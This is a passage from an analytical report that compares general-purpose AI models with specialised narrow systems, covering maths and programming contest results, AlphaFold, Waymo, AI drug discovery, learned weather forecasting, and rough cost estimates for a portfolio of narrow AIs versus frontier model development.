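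The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) describes both companies' entries as general-purpose reasoning models. That is a generous description of Google's entry, which was a general model prepared for the contest. Luong and Lockhart say the company gave it extra training in theorem proving, a collection of good solutions to other problems, and hints on how to approach IMO questions.

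Publicly available models did much worse at the time. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI chatbots claim gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that researchers tested three of them and none scored more than 13 points, with 19 needed for bronze. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, however, argues that earlier models had nearly shown the abilities that won gold. It notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already available, solved one of the harder problems when given four attempts. Still, in July 2025 a general model seems to have needed either special preparation or unreleased improvements to win gold.

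A year later, an ordinary model could reach a gold-medal score. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a test of eight models on the 2026 problems, with graders who didn't know which model had written which proof. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had supplied Nano-CC's training examples, scored 30, one point above the gold threshold, for 12 cents. The 2024 and 2026 problems were different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but easier problems could hardly explain the whole change from three days of computation and human translators to 12 cents.

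Other models got full marks at the 2026 maths Olympiad, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports a perfect score by a model from the Chinese company RedNote, also known as Xiaohongshu. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports another by a Huawei model. RedNote calls its system a large language model, but such a model may have had a lot of extra training in mathematics, so we can't tell from the name how general it is.

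In an informal test that year, the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and to a model from Axiom Math, a startup that specialises in mathematics. All four got the maximum score of 42, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The tie can't show which approach is better, but it does show that any advantage the specialist has no longer matters for problems at this level.

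### Formal proofs and research problems

Dedicated systems stayed ahead for longer on problems that require a proof in Lean. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) gives the standings in January 2026 on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. These are some of them:

| System | Problems solved | Computation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph Prover | 668 | $68 per problem on average |
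| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 chip-days per problem |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 184 attempts |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
| GPT-5 | 28 | One attempt, with 10 uses of tools |
| Kimina-Prover-7B-Distill | 10 | 192 attempts |

GPT-5 was far behind the leading systems, but it beat some specialised ones that had many more attempts. Budgets account for some of the differences in the table. Aleph Prover solved only 500 problems when it spent an average of $23 on each. GPT-5 had one short attempt, so its result is weak evidence of what it could have done with $68.

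A few months later, *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) showed how much a better procedure could help models with no extra training in formal proof. The system divides the work among agents that plan a proof, check the plan and write the Lean code. If the proof fails, it revises the plan and tries again. It solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. It also solved 10 of 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, compared with 8 for the best published open-source system. The procedure is specialised for proofs, but users can swap in a better model.

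General models are improving quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where the company's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026. A team that spent a year building a specialised mathematics model could have lost a large initial lead over general models in that time.

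AI also solved open research problems in 2026. This is a greater achievement than winning a contest but weaker evidence about specialisation, because a new proof shows only what one system could do and doesn't compare it with others on the same problem, as a contest does. Outsiders also cannot judge how general that system was if its developer calls it an internal model and says no more about its training. It could be a broad model that the company uses for everything or a version trained for months on mathematics.

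### Where specialists may still lead

Chess is the usual example of a field where specialised programs do best. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that it isn't particularly hard today to write a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest human player. This compares a specialist with a person rather than a general AI, but it illustrates the conditions that suit a specialist: fixed rules, a clear winner and as much practice as the developer can pay for. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi under these conditions, and AlphaProof's training follows the same method.

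In protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, researchers can also compare predictions with measurements and train on large archives of earlier cases. Most of what a language model learns from text is probably of little direct use for either task, so specialised systems could keep their lead longer than they did in mathematics, where much human reasoning is available as text.

Belova and colleagues cite cases where specialised systems outperformed more general approaches on hard scientific problems, but such comparisons go out of date quickly. The o1-ioi system lost its lead to the next general model, and a test against the general systems of 2020 or 2023 would be weak evidence about those of 2026. A useful new test would give a frontier general model the same archive and computing budget as the specialist, and measure its performance separately with and without the specialist's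 software.

Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026) argues in *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems* that general models often struggle to translate the terminology and style of fields such as medicine and law. The thesis cites 2024 research in which large models needed a lot of material from the field even to approach the quality of smaller specialised systems. Its example of a general model struggling with legal text is GPT-4, which is several generations old. The result may still hold for a company's private vocabulary, which no general model has seen, but for ordinary medical or legal writing it needs to be retested on current models.

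The thesis also describes a weakness of specialised systems. A translation system trained only on chemistry is unlikely to do well on texts about computing. Someone therefore has to decide where each field ends, which is hard because "medical" texts range from clinical reports to public health leaflets. A general model may be somewhat worse at each kind of text and still be more useful to a hospital that handles all of them.

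In a prominent medical test, Microsoft compared MAI-DxO, a system that takes general-purpose models through a diagnostic procedure, with physicians but not with a model trained specially for medicine. A good result is evidence that general models can be valuable in diagnosis with the right procedure around them, but it doesn't show whether specialised training would add anything. To find that out, researchers would have to put a medical model through the same procedure on the same cases.

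MAI-DxO is also hard to assign to either path. It applies general models to a narrow purpose, as do MerLean-Prover and the contest version of gpt-oss-120b. These systems are better evidence for specialised products than for specialised models.

### More computation and easier marking

The general systems that overtook specialists usually had more computation as well as broader training, and the extra computation might have helped the specialists just as much. OpenAI's paper compares o1-ioi with o3, which differ in both respects, so it doesn't show how o1-ioi would have done with o3's training budget. Nvidia's team compared specialised and general versions of the same model, which removes differences in design, but only the specialised versions had extra training. A stricter test would give the general version an equal amount of extra training on a broad mixture of tasks.

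This may be too strict for someone deciding which system to buy. Companies spend far more on a general model because they can sell it to many kinds of customer, and developers of narrow systems seldom have that much money. If the extra investment makes the general model better, the buyer benefits even if breadth contributes nothing technically. But that advantage would disappear if governments or investors moved the money to narrow AI. The results of these contests are therefore better evidence about today's market than about a world that had chosen a portfolio of narrow AIs.

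All of the best tests also use tasks with answers that graders or computers can check. This helps specialised training, which can reward a model every time a program works, and procedures such as GenCorrect, which need feedback to improve an answer. On the IOI problems, where Ultra-CC received its score on each subtask, it gained 158 points between the first round and the fifth. On the ICPC problems, where it received only a pass or fail result, the number it solved rose from 9.0 to 9.6 out of 12 and then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that this was because the simpler feedback contained less information.

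A manager's plan or a doctor's treatment may not get even that much feedback for months. Specialised systems could be harder to train for such work, and a hand-built procedure would have less feedback to guide it. General models also do worse at this kind of work, as GPT-6 Astra did in office processes. The programming and mathematics contests may therefore exaggerate how good both kinds of system are, and they don't show which kind's performance would drop more in less orderly work.

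OpenAI also tested whether its general models' progress extended beyond contests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 without a strategy designed for the test. This is good evidence that the same training made the models better at related work. But OpenAI didn't include o1-ioi in this comparison, and software problems with tests attached are easier to mark than most professional work.

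### General models that use specialised tools

Many of these systems combine general and specialised parts, so the choice between general and specialised systems is partly artificial. OpenAI trained o1 to write and run code, which let it check its programs by running them instead of relying on its own reasoning. MerLean-Prover uses Lean to reject invalid proofs. Lean can't come up with a proof, but it checks proofs far more reliably than a language model can.

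A tool can also be a narrow AI. In one part of the translation thesis, Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami uses a model that estimates translation quality in a particular field to select the examples a general language model is given before it translates a new text. The method improved the translations and needed less computation than retraining the general model. This reverses the roles in the society that Belova and colleagues propose, where a small general model selects specialists to do the work.

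These combinations support the claim that narrow systems remain valuable when general ones are available, but they give much less support to a portfolio without any general-purpose model. In the translation system and MerLean-Prover, the general model performs most of the task. AlphaProof and Nano-CC perform their main tasks without one, but a general model prepared their training material. An AGI could also use Lean or a protein predictor, so the value of these tools isn't by itself a reason to prefer the portfolio to AGI.

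For von Wendt, the more important issue is how capable the general part has to be. He opposes building a general system that people can't control, so a portfolio could include a weaker one and still meet his aim. Li and colleagues offer a little evidence on this. When they put less powerful Anthropic models into MerLean-Prover, Sonnet solved all four of the doctoral-level theorems they tried, while the still smaller Haiku solved only the two short ones. Limiting the ability of general models might therefore reduce a portfolio's performance slightly on easy problems and much more on long ones, even if every specialised tool remained available.

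## What narrow AI programmes have cost and returned

A contest score doesn't measure what a system cost to build or what people gained from using it. Von Wendt gave no figures for the extra cost of a portfolio of narrow AIs. Work on protein structure prediction, driverless cars, drug discovery and weather forecasting has now gone on long enough to provide some figures for narrow AI.

### AlphaFold

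Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does and which drugs can bind to it. Google DeepMind began working on predicting those shapes in about 2016. Winners of the field's blind prediction contest then rarely averaged more than 40 on a 100-point accuracy scale, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018. AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020, about the level the judges considered equal to experimental accuracy. In July 2021 the company released free predictions for 365,000 proteins, and a year later it had covered more than 200 million.

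The computation used to train AlphaFold was cheap. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper and colleagues, 2021) describes a training run that used 128 cores of Google's AI chips for about 11 days. At an assumed price of one dollar per core-hour, that run would have cost $34,000. The team trained five final versions and an earlier one that generated extra practice data, so all six would have cost about $200,000. Salaries and failed experiments must have cost far more. If 30 people worked for four years at $500,000 a year each, which is only a guess, salaries came to $60 million.

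Neither figure includes the cost of the data. AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive in which biologists have deposited experimentally solved structures since the early 1970s. Solving one structure can take years and cost $100,000 or more. RCSB PDB, the US organisation that helps run the archive, cites a 2017 analysis that put the cost of replicating it at $12 billion. In *Impact*, it now estimates more than $20 billion. AlphaFold's training structures stop at April 2018, so the $12 billion figure is closer to the cost of its training data. That is about 60,000 times the cost of the computation.

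Public and charitable funders had paid much of that cost over several decades, for other reasons. Preserving the data costs only about 1% as much as determining the structures, according to *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, a history of the archive. A portfolio's builders wouldn't have to pay for these structures again, but they would have to pay for equivalent data in any field where nobody has spent fifty years depositing results in one format.

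The effects of AlphaFold that researchers have measured are much smaller than the $20 trillion implied by valuing each of its 200 million predictions at $100,000. That figure overstates its value because nobody would have paid to solve most of those proteins. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) analysed about five million publications, patents and protein structures. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted new experimental structures at a rate 45–49% higher than the field's baseline, but published only 2.5% more papers. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold 2 as other work in structural biology. The study could not establish that AlphaFold 2 caused these differences, because the researchers who adopted it may have differed from the rest in ways not recorded in the data.

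Hill and Stein made a better comparison, between proteins that had no solved structure before AlphaFold and proteins that already had one. AlphaFold gave biologists much more new information about the first group, so if it was useful, research on that group should have grown faster after July 2021. Research on the first group rose by 15–40% relative to the second. But the total number of experimental structures hardly changed, and three years of data showed no increase in early drug experiments on the newly predicted proteins. The drug result is noisy, and pharmaceutical companies leave many of their experiments unpublished.

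One study found that AlphaFold's users submit far more structures, and the other found no increase in the total. Both findings can be true if biologists who were already very productive adopted AlphaFold first, which is what research by Yu, cited by Hill and Stein, found. The 45–49% figure therefore probably overstates what AlphaFold itself added. AlphaFold has still clearly changed how experimenters work. When they study a protein with no solved relative, more than half now use an AlphaFold prediction as a starting template, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*.

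AlphaFold's accuracy falls sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known related sequences, and it is weaker for proteins whose shape depends on contact with different proteins. New Mexico Consortium's *Researchers Assess AlphaFold Model Accuracy* reports that an international team checked predictions against experimental data, called them "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and concluded that experiments are still essential for the details. The larger limit is biological knowledge. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists need to learn more about what the newly predicted proteins do in the body before anyone can aim drugs at them. This fits the weak-link pattern, since AlphaFold removed almost all the cost of one step and the later steps now determine how fast the work goes.

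### Driverless cars

In 2009 Google started the self-driving car project that became Waymo. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix eleven years later, in 2020, and reached San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) reports 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. By September 2026 the service was open in 14 cities, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Bloomberg's estimates, which Herger (2026) lists by city in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* ("Four million rides a month?"), add up to a fleet of at least 3,600 cars, a third of them around San Francisco.

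Waymo has raised about $27 billion, according to the investment research firm Sacra. This total is a poor measure of what the technology cost because it only counts funding rounds since 2020, leaving out whatever Google spent in the first eleven years. It also includes $16 billion that Waymo raised in February 2026 and will spend largely on expansion. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, was to supply $13 billion of that, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). Few narrow AI projects have an owner able to fund them for seventeen years.

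Other programmes spent similar amounts and closed. General Motors bought control of Cruise in 2016, and Cruise ran up more than $10 billion in operating losses on less than $500 million of revenue, according to Lincoln Daily News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. In late 2023 a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian and dragged her. General Motors grounded the fleet and a year later stopped funding the service, Fortune (2024) reported. Apple spent over $10 billion on a car it never sold, according to a *New York Times* estimate cited by DW, though some of that went on the vehicle rather than the driving software.

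Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, had raised $3.6 billion when it shut down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ford- and VW-backed self-driving car startup Argo AI shutting down* (2022). Ford had invested in 2017, expecting to have driverless technology on the market by 2021, according to Smart Cities Dive. When Ford gave up, its technology chief, Doug Field, said that building a taxi to cope with dense city streets was "harder than putting a man on the moon" (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022, *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*). Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, put the industry's total investment in driverless technology at more than $100 billion. He added that no one had "defined a profitable business model at scale", Quartz reported.

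Safety is the benefit with the best evidence. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. The study included crashes that companies reported to the federal government from 2021 to 2024, but only those serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have told the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles without a driver, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271 million miles up to June 2026 and counts crashes in which anyone was hurt.

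| Area | IIHS: all crashes likely to reach the police | Waymo: crashes with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more (small sample) | 84% fewer |
| All areas studied | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |

The two columns measure different things, which helps explain the large gap in San Francisco. Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and in San Francisco that benchmark is more than three times the one for Phoenix. On injury crashes, the most important measure, the two methods nearly agree. The Insurance Institute, which is independent of Waymo, found 81% fewer across all four cities, and Waymo found 82% fewer.

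Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, based on about three such crashes compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. The difference is far too large to be luck, although the exact percentage could easily change. Deaths alone are too rare to compare reliably, since American drivers travel nearly 100 million miles per death.

Suppose we value each of the 55 serious crashes that Waymo avoided at $10 million, which is often how US economists value a life. This is generous, because most serious injuries aren't fatal. The total is $550 million, about 2% of what Waymo has raised. If its cars drove a hundred times as far with the same crash rates, the total would be $55 billion, about twice what Waymo has raised. That distance would still be less than 1% of the miles Americans drive in a year. Nearly all of the benefit therefore depends on how widely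 the system is used, but most of the development cost comes before it is in wide use.

Several things still limit that spread. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from California's regulator to show that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. But 47.9% of the miles its cars drove there that quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Remote staff had to help a stopped car about four times per hundred rides. Waymo also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months that summer. After seventeen years, the system does one job well within limits that people set, but it still needs people on call.

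### Drug discovery

AI drug discovery began with more data than most fields have. ChEMBL, a public database, records over 24 million measurements of how strongly molecules act on specific targets. There is much less data on what a molecule does in a sick person, because each example requires a clinical trial.

The most advanced drug to come out of generative AI is probably Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, for a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein to attack and to design the molecule. The company said in 2021 that going from the search for a target to a candidate ready for safety studies had taken under 18 months and about $2.6 million. In a trial that Xu, Ren and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98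 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo lost 20. Each group had fewer than twenty people, and the trial was designed mainly to test safety, so the result is only promising. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final stage before a company applies for approval.

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug on which the agency should decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Isomorphic Labs, which Google DeepMind's parent company founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold,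 raised $600 million in 2025 and has no approved drug either.

The tracker gives the FDA's general success rates. About 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, which tests safety in a few dozen people. About 33% of those pass Phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, and 25–30% of those pass Phase 3. Together, these rates mean that about 6% of the drugs that enter trials pass all three phases.

AI seems to have helped most in Phase 1 trials. Jayatunga and colleagues, in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), counted 21 successes among 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished Phase 1, and four among ten that had finished Phase 2. If those rates held and the Phase 3 success rate didn't change, nearly 10% of drugs entering trials would succeed instead of 6%. That would be very valuable, because the same number of attempts would produce half as many drugs again.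 But ten molecules are too few to distinguish a 40% success rate in Phase 2 from the usual 33%, and the companies chose which molecules to test.

Designing a molecule that is safe and easy for the body to absorb is mainly a chemistry problem, and there are large archives of data on it. Drugs that fail in Phase 2 usually do so because attacking the chosen protein doesn't help the patient, and existing data can't settle that for an untried protein. A narrow system can make candidates cheaper to find, but trials cost the same regardless of what proposed the drug. A superintelligence might choose better proteins to target, and this is one of the clearer cases where understanding the whole body could be worth more than skill at one step.

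### Weather forecasting

Weather models show how little a narrow system can cost when somebody else has already built the archive of past weather data. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and uses a supercomputer to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. A learned model instead uses patterns in past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from its state now and a few hours ago, and repeats the step until it reaches the day the forecaster wants. Researchers began trying this seriously for the whole globe in about 2018.

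GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, learned from 39 years of global weather records. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) describes training it on 32 of Google's AI chips for about four weeks, which would cost about $65,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The paper compares GraphCast with the leading conventional model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 1,380 combinations of quantity, altitude and time ahead, such as temperature at a certain height five days ahead. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

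The European centre put its own learned model into daily operation in February 2025, about seven years after those first attempts. It reported accuracy gains of up to 20% on some measures and a roughly thousandfold reduction in energy use per forecast. It kept running the physics-based model alongside the learned one.

The European centre had good reasons to keep its physics-based model. It used that model to produce GraphCast's training data, filling the gaps between measurements from weather stations, balloons and satellites, and it still prepares the starting point for each new forecast in much the same way. The learned models also have trouble with weather unlike anything in their training data. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the conventional model was better at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, which are the forecasts people most need to be right. A portfolio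 of narrow AIs that completely replaced the physics-based model would lose both its source of data and its best forecasts of unprecedented events.

Forecasters can measure their accuracy every day, but its value is harder to establish. A better storm forecast saves lives only if someone issues a warning and people have somewhere to go.

### Fields missing from the record

These four fields are a favourable sample. Three had an archive that others had paid for. Waymo had to gather most of its own data, but it can detect collisions fairly quickly. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI can unlock progress when the problem is a clearly defined bottleneck and data already exist. Much of the work a portfolio would have to cover has neither a clear definition nor existing data. For example, no archive records which of two management decisions was better, or how a child would have turned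 out with a different teacher.

Failures in such fields are less well documented. One exception is the MD Anderson Cancer Center's attempt to build a treatment adviser with IBM's Watson system. Auditors from the University of Texas System, which the hospital belongs to, reported in November 2016 that it had spent $62 million on the project, which is about what we guess AlphaFold cost. Doctors there never used the adviser to treat patients. The two projects turned out differently largely because a protein has one main structure to check a prediction against, while experts disagree about the best treatment for many cancers, and a treatment's results may take years to appear.

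Developers also start with domains where the potential return is large and success looks possible, so the thousandth domain will probably return less than the first four. But a system for it may cost less to build, because the methods are public. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code, for example, and later teams could start from it.

### What a portfolio might cost

We can still use the four records to set rough limits on the cost of one domain. In the illustration below, we invented the number and mix of domains and the savings from sharing. For 1,000 domains, the number in the thousand-network bet, the total would be $60 billion if each cost the $60 million we guessed for AlphaFold, with its data already in place. It would be $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of what the world produces in a year, if each cost $25 billion, a little less than Waymo has raised.

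The true figure must lie between those limits, since most tasks don't involve driving a car near pedestrians. Suppose 900 of the domains already have good data, another 80 each need a new dataset costing $2 billion (a tenth of the estimate for the Protein Data Bank), and the last 20 are physical jobs in which a mistake can kill someone.

| Kind of domain | Number | Cost of each | Total if separate | Total with sharing |
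|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good data already exist | 900 | $60 million | $54 billion | $27 billion |
| Someone has to collect the data | 80 | $2.06 billion | $165 billion | $18 billion |
| Dangerous physical work | 20 | $25 billion | $500 billion | $180 billion |
| All | 1,000 | | $719 billion | $225 billion |

The figures in the last column are based on the assumptions that common tools and staff halve the cost of building each system in the first two rows, and that each new dataset serves ten domains, as the Protein Data Bank has served many programs. The 20 physical jobs are also assumed to fall into four families of five. The first job in each family costs the full $25 billion, and the other four cost $5 billion each because they reuse its sensors, simulators and safety methods. For example, a company that had built a driverless taxi might adapt it for lorries or delivery vans.

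Sharing cuts the total cost by more than two-thirds. With or without sharing, the total is well under 1% of a year's world output, and the work would take many years, so von Wendt's portfolio looks affordable on these assumptions. But those assumptions could easily be wrong. The 20 dangerous jobs account for 70% of the cost without sharing and 80% with it, so the total depends more on how many of them there are than on anything about the other 980 jobs. Building 20 more of them separately would add $500 billion.

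Failed attempts would add to the cost. The $25 billion is based on one company, and Farley's estimate for the whole industry was four times as much. If every dangerous job took $100 billion of investment across all the companies that tried it, separate programmes would cost about $2.2 trillion. Data could be just as expensive. At the cost of the Protein Data Bank, eighty new archives would take $1.6 trillion, against $160 billion for eight shared ones. A government or foundation that wanted a portfolio of narrow AIs might therefore do the most good by paying for shared archives, which no single developer has much reason to fund.

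The estimate leaves out running costs, the cost of linking the systems and the wages of the people who coordinate them. It also leaves out clinical trials, though an AGI's drugs would need those too. Building systems for 1,000 domains may not bring coverage to about 95%, the level at which a portfolio provides a large share of an AGI's benefits in the economic models.

Covering small tasks could be the larger problem. At $60 million each, another 10,000 systems for tasks such as checking a particular kind of customs form would cost $600 billion, nearly as much as the whole separate portfolio. If developers could instead adapt an existing general-purpose model to each task for $1 million, the same 10,000 would cost $10 billion, plus a share of what that model cost.

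## What general-purpose AI has cost and returned

Adapting a general-purpose model to a small task is cheap only because somebody has already paid for the model. That cost has become easier to estimate in 2026 because Anthropic filed to go public and OpenAI's 2025 accounts reached the press.

### Research, training and serving

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), divides an AI laboratory's use of computing into research, training and serving. Research consists largely of small experimental runs that test new data and methods. Training produces the final model and can take tens of thousands of chips in a single data centre. Serving, or inference, runs the finished model for its users. The cost of serving rises with every request, while the cost of research and training does not depend on the number of users.

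*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Its operating costs were $17.5 billion, so it made a small operating loss after a profit the quarter before. Nearly $10 billion of those costs went on computing and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, as Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If this spending grew steadily fourfold each year, Anthropic has spent about $29 billion on computing in total, close to what Waymo has raised for driverless cars.

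Customers have paid much of that cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had spent only about $10 billion more than it earned. Cruise lost about as much on driverless taxis before General Motors gave up on it. A general-purpose model can start earning money from the first few kinds of work it does well, which helps pay for the next model, whereas a driverless car earns almost nothing until it can drive safely without a driver.

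OpenAI's accounts look much worse, with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter that relies on press reports of the audited figures. AI revenue is also concentrated in OpenAI and Anthropic. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what those two earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

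The share of this spending that goes on training is harder to estimate. The anonymous *Private Company Research Note* cites leaked figures that put Anthropic's 2025 training costs at $4.1 billion and its gross margin at 40%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. If the leaked figures are right, serving cost about $840 million in the third quarter of 2025, and training averaged about $1 billion a quarter. The source is weak, but this split between training and serving is plausible for a company that was still fairly small. The cost of serving has probably grown faster since then, because revenue has.

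Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If it lasts five years, a year's use costs about $8.5 billion. By this rough calculation, a developer that used the whole centre for three months to train one model would use about $2.1 billion of computing, excluding the research that preceded it.

### The spending on data centres

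Most of the money goes into buildings and chips that the laboratories rent. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts US spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of national income. Some of this would have happened without AI. Spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend is 1.3% of national income, or roughly $440 billion a year.

Forecasts are much higher. According to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026), the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, which would be larger relative to the US economy than the railway or telecommunications booms. Nolan reports that Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of spending. About half of that is due before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026).

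Only part of this cost is attributable to frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Other companies used the rest, some of it for their own general-purpose models and some for narrower work. A portfolio of narrow AIs would also need data centres.

### Spreading the cost over many domains

The best economic argument for a general-purpose model is that its builders pay for most of it once. Suppose the model costs *F* to develop and *a* to adapt to each new domain, while a separate narrow system costs *b*. The general model is the cheaper choice once the number of domains is greater than

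*F*/(*b* − *a*).

This example sets *b* at $60 million, the guess for AlphaFold, and *a* at $1 million. If *F* is the leaked $4.1 billion for a year's training, the general model becomes cheaper at about 70 domains. If *F* is $29 billion, the estimated cost of all Anthropic's computing so far, it becomes cheaper at about 490. If narrow developers halve the cost of each system by sharing tools and staff, recovering the same $29 billion takes 1,000 domains, the size of the portfolio in the earlier estimate.

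These sums treat *F* as a single payment, but a laboratory that wants to keep its customers has to train a better model every few months. AlphaFold 2 was still useful years after its release. Competition forces much of the retraining, though, and a buyer who is happy with last year's model can keep using it.

The larger weakness is that the saving applies to domains that already have good data, which make up less than a tenth of the estimated cost of separate systems. The rest of that cost is for collecting missing data and for dangerous physical jobs. A general model trained on every surgery textbook still lacks records of how an operation feels to the surgeon's hands, and someone has to collect them whether the system is general or narrow. Breadth would save money there only if what the model had learned elsewhere reduced the number of examples or the amount of testing it needed. That may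 be true of robots, but no accounts yet show it.

Which model is cheaper also depends on how often people perform the task. If an adapted general model costs one cent per use and a specialist costs a tenth of a cent, the specialist saves 0.9 cents each time and recovers its extra $59 million in building costs after about 6.6 billion uses. Reading road scenes easily passes that figure, but checking a rare customs form never will. General models, which share development costs across tasks, are therefore cheaper for the many tasks people perform less often, and specialists are cheaper for the few performed billions of times.

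Builders of a portfolio could get the same saving without an AGI, because many developers release their general-purpose models for free. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. *F* is close to zero for a builder who is willing to start from such a model.

### The falling price of a given performance

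General models are also getting cheaper to use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compared the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates over three years. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

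Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. They fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level of performance, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra for it.

Other estimates differ widely. An earlier one by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work by Erol and colleagues that found the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. For *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu collected about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices only halved each year.

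| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given test score | 13-fold |
| Erol and colleagues | A correct answer on two mathematics tests | 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold |
| Zhu | Posted prices, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold |
| Zhu | Posted price of the same model | 1.1-fold |
| Zhu | A completed task | No further fall |

Much of the gap between 13-fold and 2.1-fold probably comes from which models' prices are counted. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model on any given day, but many customers buy others. Zhu's figure is also sensitive to the choice of tests. It changes by two-thirds when tests whose questions may have leaked into training data are left out.

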